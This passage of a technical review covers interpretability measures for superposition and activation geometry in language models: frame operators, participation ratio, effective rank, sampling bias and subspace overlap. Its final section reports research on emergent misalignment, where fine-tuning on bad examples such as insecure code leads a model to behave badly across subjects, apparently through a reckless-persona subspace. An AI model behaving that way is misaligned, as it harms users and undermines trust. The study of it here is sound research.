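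The pattern matters because superposition helps a network most at high sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.99, about ten of the 1,024 features are active on a typical input. At low sparsity, saturation doesn't require superposition. A network that gives 512 features a dimension each and drops the rest has a total dimensionality of exactly 512, and all its remaining features are localised. Scherlis and colleagues list this as the simplest way to use the full capacity, and Elhage and colleagues found that toy models trained on dense inputs do something similar. Interpreting a total close to m therefore also requires a count of the represented features.

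### How close random directions come

A total close to m also needs a comparison with directions that no training has arranged. Since random directions of length one have an average squared overlap of 1/m, the denominator of D_i is about 1 + (d − 1)/m, which gives

D_i ≈ m/(m + d − 1), and a total of about dm/(m + d − 1).

With 1,024 features, this baseline comes out as follows:

| Dimensions (m) | Total dimensionality of random directions | Percentage of m |
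|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.8 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 60.3 | 94.2% |
| 128 | 113.9 | 89.0% |
| 256 | 205.0 | 80.1% |
| 512 | 341.6 | 66.7% |

In the narrowest networks, a total close to m is weak evidence of learned structure, because random directions fall short by less than 2%. In the widest ones, random directions would fall short by a third, so a total close to 512 shows that training has changed the arrangement. It might have done this by forming tight frames, dropping features, or both.

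Random directions also show that near-saturation doesn't imply localisation. The eigenvalues of their frame operator are almost certainly all different, so each eigenspace is a line. In 16 dimensions, a random direction is spread over all 16 lines, with an average share of 1/16 in each. The total dimensionality is still close to 16 because the eigenvalues are fairly close together, and spreading over similar eigenvalues reduces a feature's dimensionality very little.

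Ivanov and colleagues show that if all the eigenvalues in a feature's spectral measure lie within 10% of the midpoint of their range, the feature's dimensionality is at most 1% below its leverage. Exact saturation means that each feature lies in one eigenspace, but features can be spread over every eigenspace when the total dimensionality is only 1% short. The measured shares are therefore better evidence of localisation than the totals.

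However, those shares depend on how a researcher groups the eigenvalues. In the hand-game example, if training makes the direction for rock 1% longer, the eigenvalue 3/2 splits into about 1.52 along rock's direction and 1.5 at right angles to it in the same plane. Rock is still localised, but paper and scissors now have a quarter of their squared length in one eigenspace and three quarters in the other, even though their dimensionalities hardly change.

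Eigenvalues in a trained network are rarely exactly equal, so the researcher has to decide how close two must be to count as the same. Under a strict tolerance, paper and scissors would count as delocalised, while under a loose enough one, all 16 eigenspaces of the random directions would merge and all of those features would count as localised.

### Equal eigenvalues hide separate groups

Features in different eigenspaces never overlap, but F doesn't determine which features overlap within an eigenspace.

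Write e_1 for (1, 0) and e_2 for (0, 1), and consider two ways of placing four features in a plane:

- **Opposite pairs:** e_1, −e_1, e_2 and −e_2. Each feature overlaps with one other, with an inner product of −1.
- **Two bases at 45 degrees:** e_1, e_2, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Each feature overlaps with two others, with inner products of about 0.71 in absolute value.

Both arrangements have F = 2I, where I is the identity matrix, so the whole plane is one eigenspace. Every feature has the same spectral measure and a dimensionality of 1/2. The Gram matrices also have the same eigenvalues (2, 2, 0 and 0). But two pairs of features overlap in one arrangement, and four pairs overlap in the other.

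The two opposite pairs don't interfere with each other, but they share an eigenspace of F. If e_2 and −e_2 were 10% longer, the eigenvalues would be 2 and 2.42 and the pairs would have separate eigenspaces, although their overlap is zero in both cases. In Ivanov and colleagues' example, the hand game and the coin have separate eigenspaces only because a triangle and an opposite pair happen to have different eigenvalues. With two triangles in orthogonal planes, all six features lie in a single four-dimensional eigenspace with eigenvalue 3/2.

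Such coincidences are likely in toy models, where training often produces many copies of one shape. Thirty opposite pairs in 30 dimensions would put 60 features in one eigenspace, although each feature overlaps with only one other.

A simpler way to find the groups is to link every two features whose inner product is not zero, then collect the features connected through any chain of links. The result doesn't depend on how the features are numbered, and it separates groups that have equal eigenvalues. In a trained network, this method needs a cut-off below which an inner product counts as zero, but grouping eigenvalues needs a cut-off too. So the fact that renumbering scrambles the Gram matrix is a weaker argument for F than it first appears.

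For delocalised features, the spectral measures put a ceiling on the overlap. The inner product w_i·w_j is the sum of the inner products of the two features' projections onto each eigenspace, so

|w_i·w_j| ≤ |w_i| |w_j| Σ_e √(p_ie p_je).

Spectral measures give no matching lower bound on the size of the inner product, because the projections within an eigenspace can be orthogonal and the contributions of different eigenspaces can cancel. In the ring of six features from the previous section, each feature has a third of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 2, half in the one with eigenvalue 1.5, and a sixth in the one with eigenvalue 0.5. All six spectral measures are therefore identical and the upper bound is 1 for every pair, but neighbours have an inner product of −1/2 and all other pairs are orthogonal.

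### Reversing a direction

The frame operator also stays the same when a feature direction w_i changes to −w_i, because the minus signs cancel in w_i w_iᵀ. The spectral measures and dimensionalities don't change either, but the sign change can severely impair recovery.

The three hand-game directions add up to zero, like the colour directions, so reversing rock's direction makes it the sum of the directions for paper and scissors. Rock alone then produces the same activations as paper and scissors together, so no decoder can tell these inputs apart.

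Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for this kind of failure when features are either on or off and the decoder computes ReLU(Gf + b). With a suitable b, the decoder can identify every combination of at most k active features if and only if, for each feature i, the k largest positive overlaps plus the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative overlaps add up to less than |w_i|². The original triangle passes for k = 2, with a sum of 1/2. After the reversal, rock has two positive overlaps of 1/2, which add up to 1, so the new arrangement fails the test.

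Shi and colleagues likewise treat feature dimensionality as a geometric statistic that does not specify a decoder or its accuracy. F also cannot show whether gestures share a plane because they are related or because they rarely occur together.

### From toy models to trained networks

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge three limits on their results. The spectral measure fully characterises interference only if features are localised, and nobody had directly measured localisation in large networks when they wrote. Recovering the full geometry requires saturation, which they verified only in toy models. The toy results are also unusually clean because the model reconstructs its own input, so the feature directions affect the loss only through the Gram matrix.

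Ivanov and colleagues do offer an argument for why localisation might persist during training. They derive how G changes under gradient descent with very small steps, separating changes in the eigenvalues from the movement of features between eigenspaces. In symmetrical tight frames whose features are all equally sparse, features do not move between eigenspaces. Such an arrangement is a fixed point with respect to this movement, but fixed points can be unstable, and they only hypothesise that this one is stable.

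Their reason for expecting localisation in larger models is indirect. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that the eigenvalues computed from trained weight matrices often have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few values far above the rest. In the physics of disordered systems, heavy tails tend to accompany localised eigenvectors, which are concentrated on a few coordinates. A localised feature is concentrated on a few eigenspaces, which is a different property, so the analogy justifies measuring spectral shares in trained networks but cannot replace the measurement.

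Such a measurement also needs a matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The method accepts any W, and in the toy model W has such columns by construction, but the columns of a weight matrix inside a language model usually correspond to neurons or other coordinates. A researcher would first have to estimate the feature directions, and F depends on the whole list. If the list contained rock twice, for example, the eigenvalue 3/2 would split into 5/2 and 3/2, and paper and scissors would no longer be localised. Researchers can compute the covariance of the activations without knowing any feature directions, and it is proportional to F if all the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

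## What the covariance of activations reveals about features

The activation covariance, an m-by-m matrix C, depends on the feature directions and also on how the feature values vary together.

### From features to covariance

Write f̄ for the average feature values and h̄ for the average activations. Since h = Wf, each input's deviation from the average is h − h̄ = W(f − f̄). The covariance is the average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ over inputs, and W is the same for every input, so

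C = WΣWᵀ.

Here Σ is the d-by-d covariance matrix of the feature values. Real activations may also contain a part that no feature explains, so Shi and colleagues add a residual to h. If the residual is independent of the features, its covariance adds to C.

When the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², Σ is σ² times the identity, so C = σ²F and the covariance has the same eigenspaces as the frame operator. Other feature covariances can occasionally preserve these eigenspaces too. For example, the three colour directions add up to zero, so if every pair of colours has the same correlation ρ, the correlations only rescale the covariance, giving C = (1 − ρ)σ²F.

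When features have unequal variances, C is usually not proportional to F. For uncorrelated features, C is the sum of σ_i² w_i w_iᵀ, so each feature contributes in proportion to its variance. Suppose the features of the hand game and the coin are independently on or off, with each gesture on 10% of the time and each side of the coin on 1% of the time. Each gesture then has a variance of 0.09, and each side of the coin 0.0099. The eigenvalues of F are 1.5 for the gesture plane and 2 for the coin axis, but those of C are 0.135 and about 0.02. The coin axis is more crowded than the gesture plane but has less variance, because its features are rarely active.

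Features of text differ greatly in frequency, so C is unlikely to be proportional to F in a language model. The large eigenvalues of C correspond to directions in which activations vary a lot, and that variance may come from many features or from a few common ones.

### Two ways to count dimensions

Researchers often reduce the spectrum of C to an effective number of dimensions. The participation ratio is

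PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of C. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, it equals m when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance lies along one line.

The entropy-based effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, q_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j, and is

exp(−Σ q_i log q_i).

It has the same two extremes. For eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 16²/86, or about 3.0. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which have an entropy of 1.875 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.875, or about 3.7. Adding a long tail of small eigenvalues separates the measures further:

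| Measure | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | The same plus 100 eigenvalues of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Effective rank | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Rank (number of non-zero eigenvalues) | 5 | 105 |

The tail holds a fifth of the variance. It triples the effective rank but affects the participation ratio much less, because squaring the eigenvalues leaves the small ones with very little weight.

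A third measure, RankMe, is easy to confuse with the effective rank. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, points out that RankMe's original definition uses the entropy of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues when the activations are centred. For the five eigenvalues above, this gives 4.6, compared with 3.7 for the effective rank. Papers also use the name "RankMe" for the effective rank, so comparing results between papers requires checking their formulas first.

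None of these measures depends on the total amount of variance. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 language models and converted them to vectors with a text-embedding model. The metaphors about time were among the least varied, and about 80% compared time to a river. Yet this topic ranked at or near the top on both participation ratio and effective rank, because the small remaining differences pointed in many directions.

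### Spectra measured in language models

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) measures how these numbers change with the hidden width of a language model's feed-forward blocks. These blocks map each activation vector to a hidden layer, usually a wider one, apply a non-linear function and project the result back. Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch, giving each size eight hidden widths from one to eight times the width of the rest of the model. They computed the covariance of the hidden activations just before the projection back.

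Three of the eight widths show the pattern, with the participation ratio first and the effective rank second:

| Model size | 1× width | 4× width | 8× width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 11 and 112 | 13 and 338 | 46 and 975 |
| 130 million | 14 and 135 | 25 and 582 | 53 and 1,257 |
| 250 million | 20 and 221 | 29 and 717 | 80 and 1,777 |

The largest hidden layer of the 250-million-parameter model has 6,144 dimensions. Its participation ratio is about 1.3% of that number, and its effective rank is about 29%.

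Jha and Reagen fitted power laws across all eight widths. The effective rank grew with exponents of 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 for the three model sizes. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width doubles the measure. The exponents for the participation ratio were only 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41. They conclude that widening a block mostly adds directions with little variance.

The evidence for the exact exponents of the participation ratio is weak. In the 250-million-parameter model, the ratio went from 59 to 23 and then to 66 as the width grew from five to seven times the base. The reported intervals around the exponents include zero for the smallest and largest models. The gap between the participation ratio and the effective rank is much clearer, since the effective rank was at least eight times as large in every model at every width.

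In one case, the spectrum also tracked a training failure. Jha and Reagen moved normalisation to after each block in the 250-million-parameter model. At 2.67 times the base width, nearly all the variance then fell into one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1,428, compared with 27 at the base width. Normalising the block's weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25. Jha and Reagen caution that such correlations don't establish causation, and their models have at most 250 million parameters. In *NerVE* (2026), they report that spectral measures of feed-forward blocks also correlate with generalisation under other designs and optimisers.

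However, a higher effective rank isn't always better. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on held-out text was 75% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, while its effective rank rose from 175 to 329 out of 1,024. This happened in all three training runs.

In larger models, the effective rank of the activations can both rise and fall during training, even while the loss falls steadily. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured it at the last token of each text as OLMo-2 and Pythia models trained. The effective rank first dropped, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again.

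They also tested how much the high-variance directions matter. In six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, removing either the top 10 or the top 50 eigenvectors changed accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only the top 50 reduced accuracy from 84–97% to 31–33%. The information the models needed for this task was therefore spread over directions with less variance, so a feature can matter to the output even if it has a small share of the variance. These directions have little effect on the participation ratio.

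### The mean and the largest activations

The formula for C subtracts the mean activation h̄. Without this step, the matrix is C + h̄h̄ᵀ, which has an extra term along h̄. Suppose that a layer has 100 dimensions and 100 orthogonal features, each independently on for 10% of inputs. All 100 eigenvalues of C are 0.09, so the participation ratio is 100. The mean activation has squared length 100 × 0.1² = 1, so without centring one eigenvalue rises to 1.09 and the participation ratio falls to about 50, even though the features are the same and still don't overlap.

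Wang found that centring can reverse a trend. When the learning rate was too high, RankMe fell in all three training runs without centring but rose in two of them with centring. Centring also removes from C any feature that has the same value on every input, because that feature has no variance. In a sample of only French text, for example, a feature for French could be missing from C.

Very large activations cause a bigger distortion. In many language models, a few coordinates take values thousands of times larger than usual, mostly on the first token of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that these massive activations force the uncentred spectrum to concentrate. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A is at least v·Av for any unit vector v. If v points along the first token's activation, v·Av includes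 the whole squared length of that activation. If that activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total squared length.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and tested its cause in LLaMA3 8B. They removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token, which kept that token's activation at an ordinary length. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits in the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02 bits.

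Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem, because the large component is present on some tokens and absent on others. If one token in 100 has an extra component 100 times as long as the typical deviation of the others, the variance of that component is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 times the rest of the variance combined, or about 99% of the trace of C.

Wang found that one direction in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of 1,024, although the model was working normally. When Wang rescaled every token's activation to the same length, the effective rank rose to 309. Rescaling makes the rest of the spectrum visible, but it also divides every feature value by a length that depends on all the active features, so it can create correlations that the original feature values didn't have.

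The dominant direction may also be useful to the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, where the first token's activation grows abruptly and becomes nearly the same for all inputs. Many attention heads then attend to that token. Weakening this effect improved performance, but removing it entirely made performance worse.

### The bias from too few inputs

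A covariance matrix estimated from P inputs has at most P − 1 non-zero eigenvalues after centring, however many dimensions the layer has. The participation ratio computed from this matrix is too low even when P is well above the true participation ratio.

To see why, write x_i for the centred activation on input i. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the measured covariance is

Σ λ² = (1/P²) Σ_i Σ_j (x_i·x_j)².

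Pairs of different inputs estimate the true sum of squared eigenvalues. The P terms that pair an input with itself equal |x_i|⁴, which is usually much larger. If the activations have similar lengths, these terms add about T²/P, where T is the total variance. They enlarge the denominator of the participation ratio, so that

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/P.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of the formula for experiments that also record only Q neurons from a larger population. This version adds 1/Q to the denominator. With a true participation ratio of 50, 200 inputs and 100 recorded neurons, it predicts a measured value of 1/(0.02 + 0.005 + 0.01), or about 29.

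The correction averages only products in which the inputs are all different and the neurons are all different, in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates isn't unbiased. In simulations with noise and a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

For an artificial network, researchers can usually record every neuron, so only the number of inputs matters. Chun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

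That rise peaked in the middle layers, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the spectrum of LLaMA3 8B almost reduced to one direction. The results probably differ because Queipo-de-Llano's team included the first token of each text, while Chun and colleagues used only the last. The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of formula. It also affects the correction, which assumes independent inputs, because tokens from the same text are related. Wang's sample of about 31,000 tokens came from only 256 texts.

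### Overlap and co-occurrence look the same

With perfect sampling and no massive activations, C still doesn't determine how features are arranged. Consider two pairs of features in a plane, all with variance 1:

- **Orthogonal but correlated:** the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the feature values have correlation 0.5.
- **Overlapping but uncorrelated:** the directions are (0.966, 0.259) and (0.259, 0.966), which are 60 degrees apart, and the feature values have correlation 0.

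In the first case, W is the identity and C equals Σ, with 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. In the second, Σ is the identity and C equals F, whose diagonal entries are 0.966² + 0.259² = 1 and whose off-diagonal entries are 2 × 0.966 × 0.259 = 0.5. The two covariance matrices are identical, so they have the same eigenvectors, the same eigenvalues (1.5 and 0.5) and the same participation ratio (1.6).

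So a large eigenvalue may mean that features share a direction or that they tend to occur together. The two effects can also cancel. If the overlapping pair has correlation −0.5, C becomes 0.75 times the identity. Its eigenvalues are equal and its participation ratio is 2, the same as for two uncorrelated features at right angles, each with variance 0.75. Overlap combined with negative correlation is plausible in a trained network, since features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with the least interference.

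### The spectrum cannot count features

The covariance C doesn't determine the number of features either. The d unit directions pointing to the corners of a regular polygon form a tight frame in the plane, with F equal to d/2 times the identity. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 2/d, C is the identity. Three features with variance 2/3 therefore have the same covariance as five with variance 2/5, or as two features at right angles with variance 1. The participation ratio and the effective rank are 2 in all these cases, and would also be 2 for a thousand features arranged in a regular polygon with variance 2/1000.

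No summary of the eigenvalues can determine how many features the layer represents, because the rank of C can't exceed m and the spectrum therefore has at most m non-zero values, regardless of the number of features. For this reason, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) distinguish the number of significant dimensions from the number of features per neuron, which they estimate with sparse autoencoders, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

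The general reason is that many matrices have the same product. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let A = WΣ^½, so that C = AAᵀ. Now take any matrix Q with QQᵀ equal to the identity. Then

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ = C.

The columns of AQ could therefore also be the directions of uncorrelated features with variance 1. Q can have more columns than rows, so AQ can give more feature directions than A.

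The eigenvectors of C, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are always one solution. They give at most m directions, all orthogonal, so every activation covariance is compatible with a layer whose features do not overlap. Principal component analysis describes data by the eigenvectors of the covariance, so it returns these directions whether or not they match the network's features.

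The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. Common methods record both networks on the same inputs and check whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations. For inputs with feature values f and g, the inner product of the activations is fᵀGg, so it depends on the Gram matrix G as well as the features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated that if two networks represent the same d uncorrelated, equal-variance features along independent random directions in m dimensions, their expected similarity is about m/(m + d), where 1 is a perfect match. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.045.

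In their simulations, networks that shared only some features could score higher than networks with identical features, if the latter compressed their features more. A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks represent different things. Random directions are close to a worst case, though, and networks with similar training may arrange their features more similarly.

### How sparse features can break the tie

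If the feature values follow a joint normal distribution, so do the activations. The mean and covariance then determine the whole distribution, so no amount of data could distinguish between sets of feature directions that produce the same mean and covariance. But when features are sparse, many inputs activate only one feature, and the activations on those inputs reveal its direction.

Suppose that the features in the two pairs above are on or off, each with probability 0.1. Both covariance matrices shrink by the same factor, 0.09, and remain identical, but the activations do not:

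| Active features | Orthogonal, correlation 0.5 | 60 degrees apart, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0), on 85.5% of inputs | (0, 0), on 81% |
| First only | (1, 0), on 4.5% | (0.966, 0.259), on 9% |
| Second only | (0, 1), on 4.5% | (0.259, 0.966), on 9% |
| Both | (1, 1), on 5.5% | (1.225, 1.225), on 1% |

A scatter plot would show the difference between the two cases, but in a layer with thousands of dimensions, a researcher needs statistics that detect it. The covariance uses products of two activations, and higher-order statistics use products of three or more.

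For independent features that all have the same third central moment μ (the average cube of a feature's deviation from its mean), the average cube of v·(h − h̄) is

μ Σ_i (w_i·v)³.

With two features at right angles, this quantity peaks when v points along either of them. With three features at 120 degrees, it has three equal peaks, one along each feature direction. With the pentagon, it is zero for every v. Third-order statistics can therefore distinguish sets of two, three and five features that have the same covariance, provided that μ isn't zero. For on/off features, μ is nonzero unless p is 1/2. Finding the pentagon's directions this way requires fifth powers, whose averages depend heavily on rare, large values and so need much more data to estimate.

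Sparsity also does not fully determine the features. The four points of the orthogonal pair can be described with a third feature, in direction (1, 1), so that each input has at most one active feature. This description is sparser, but it uses one more feature, and the new direction overlaps with both of the others. A method that strongly prefers few active features could therefore report superposition where the original features were orthogonal.

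Shi and colleagues treat identifying unknown directions as a separate problem from reading values along known ones. The proofs they review, which show when directions can be identified, depend on specific assumptions about how the activations arise. They also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

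## Overlap between the subspaces of whole concepts

The Gram matrix and the frame operator represent each feature as a single direction, but some concepts span more than one dimension. For example, a model that arranges the seven days of the week in a circle uses a plane. If a researcher treats the days as seven separate features in that plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of about 0.62. This is heavy overlap by every pairwise measure, even though it may only reflect the order of the week. The researcher can instead treat the plane as one feature and measure its overlap with the subspaces of other concepts.

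### Features that need several dimensions

Two unrelated features also span a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are independent or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. A feature made up of the latitude and longitude of places would be reducible if the two were independent. A code with one axis per dog breed is reducible because it has parts that never occur together.

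Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. It would be 2/7 for seven evenly spaced points on a circle, because no line passes through more than two of them. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

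Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and examining what each group contributed to the activations. In one of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. That group ranked ninth on the two scores combined. The circle appeared in the second and third principal components because the first reflected the overall strength of the activation.

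Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle of weekdays to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so having the circle isn't enough for the task.

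Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to suspect that the method missed some. They found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, but sparse autoencoders often split one curve among many directions that each respond to part of it. These directions need not be similar, so grouping them by cosine similarity can miss the curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead group them by co-activation, including pairs that tend not to activate together.

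*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found a narrower role for the weekday circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle is present at the position of the day named in the question. But at the final position, where the model combines that day with the number of days to add, it computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then converts the result to a day. A circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22–25, although information about the answer emerges by layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the sum from a plain addition prompt into a question about days, the model gave the matching day at least 40% of the time.

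The two sets of interventions are compatible because changing the circle at the input changes which day the model reads, however it then does the addition.

### Giving a concept a subspace

To find a concept's subspace, a researcher collects inputs on which the concept varies and other properties vary as little as possible. The researcher then computes the covariance matrix of the m-dimensional activations over these inputs and keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These orthogonal unit vectors form the columns of an m-by-k matrix U.

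The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues don't always encode the concept of interest. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested linear probes that identify which of ten languages a word comes from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and most BLOOM models, probes on the eigenvectors with 98% of the variance had accuracy near the chance level of 10%, while probes on the remaining directions had at least 99% accuracy.

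Labels can help exclude irrelevant variance. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) takes the leading directions of the covariance between activations and correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses translated mathematics problems to test another method, which averages the activations for each language before looking for directions. With eleven languages, the differences between the averages span at most ten dimensions, so k can be at most ten.

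### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Let A and B be k-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal bases U and V. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in A and a vector in B. Each later angle is the smallest angle between a vector in A and a vector in B that are orthogonal to the vectors already chosen from their own subspaces. The cosines of the k angles are the singular values of UᵀV, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of (UᵀV)ᵀ(UᵀV).

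The subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine:

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k) / k.

The numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, and it doesn't depend on which bases the researcher picks. If the subspaces have different dimensions, k is the smaller dimension, and the score is 1 when the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

Two planes in three dimensions show how the score works. Let A contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let B contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, cos φ, sin φ). UᵀV then has 1 and cos φ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

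overlap = (1 + cos²φ)/2.

The overlap between two planes in three-dimensional space can't fall below 1/2, because the planes always share at least a line. It equals 1/2 when they meet at 90 degrees, like a wall and a floor. In general, two k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space share at least 2k − m dimensions, so when 2k exceeds m their overlap is at least (2k − m)/k.

Random subspaces overlap more than this minimum. Two random unit vectors have an average squared inner product of 1/m, so a random unit vector's projection onto a k-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of k/m. The overlap is the average of k such squared lengths, so its chance level is also k/m. For example, two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3.

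For subspaces of different dimensions, the chance level is the larger dimension divided by m. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this chance level when comparing groups of autoencoder directions from runs with different random seeds. The average overlap was 0.683 in GPT-2, where chance is 0.592, and 0.274 in Pythia-6.9B, where chance is 0.029. The Pythia overlap is further above chance, despite being lower, because the Pythia group spans a much smaller share of its model's dimensions.

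### How much variance another subspace captures

Subspace overlap gives every dimension of a subspace equal weight, even if the concept barely varies along some of them. A second measure takes the variance into account. If C_A is the covariance of the activations for concept A, and V is a basis for B's subspace, then the share of A's variance that B's subspace captures is

trace(VᵀC_A V) / trace(C_A),

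where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The share of one concept's variance that another concept's subspace captures is not symmetric. Suppose concept A has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while concept B has a variance of 5 along the first axis and 5 along the third. The overlap of their planes is 1/2, but B's plane captures 90% of A's variance, while A's plane captures 50% of B's.

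Neuroscientists use a version called the alignment index. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaching movements. They divided the preparatory variance captured by the top ten components of movement activity by the preparatory variance captured by the top ten components of preparatory activity. The index was close to zero in both monkeys, although most neurons were active during both preparation and movement.

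*On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings* (May, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed an earlier measure related to the symmetric one, the eigenspace overlap score, to compare a table of word vectors with a compressed copy. The subspaces it compares lie in a space with one axis per word, not in activation space. A linear model's predictions for all the words lie in the span of the table's columns, so the score measures how well compression preserves the predictions available to such a model.

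May and colleagues divide by the larger dimension. If compression keeps only half of a table's principal components, their score is 1/2, while the subspace overlap defined above is 1. Their score tracked performance on downstream tasks better than earlier measures did, but this doesn't show whether overlap in activation space predicts errors or side effects.

### Five hidden processes in one transformer

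Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used synthetic data to test whether a network represents separate concepts in separate subspaces. They ran five independent random processes and combined their outputs into a single token at each step. They trained a small transformer only on these tokens, numbered 0 to 431, with nothing to indicate that each one encoded five outputs.

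Predicting the next token requires tracking what the past reveals about each process. Three coordinates describe this information for each process, but a constraint leaves only two free. A network can therefore track the five processes separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions to hold 95% of the variance, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. A wider model with 480 dimensions could have held the joint representation, but it also used far fewer dimensions than that representation needs.

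Shai and colleagues then found a subspace for each process by varying that process while holding the other four fixed. The numbers of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance added up to 14 across the five processes, compared with 12 for all the data together. They interpret the closeness of these numbers as a sign that the subspaces are approximately orthogonal, since shared directions would make the sum larger than the total.

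That check can pass even when the subspaces overlap. For example, two lines 30 degrees apart, with equal variance along each, need one dimension each and two together. Their dimensions add up exactly, but their overlap is cos²30°, or 0.75.

The direct measurement of overlap is better evidence. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two principal components of each process. This matches the prediction that each process needs two dimensions.

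In another experiment, random tokens replaced some of the true ones, creating dependencies between the processes that a ten-dimensional representation could not capture. The transformer still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions early in training, then expanded them when there was enough noise. These results show that the transformer tends to use separate subspaces, but the processes were synthetic and independent by design. Concepts in ordinary text rarely vary one at a time, so they are harder to isolate.

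### A persona shared by four subjects

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured subspace overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 5,120 dimensions. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to behave badly on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples from one, such as insecure code. Nadaf asked whether the model already had a shared representation of a reckless author before any such fine-tuning.

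For each of 12 prompts in a subject, the model wrote an answer under neutral instructions. It then read that answer twice, once after a description of a reckless writer and once after a description of a careful one. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf collected these differences at 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per subject, and kept their four leading directions.

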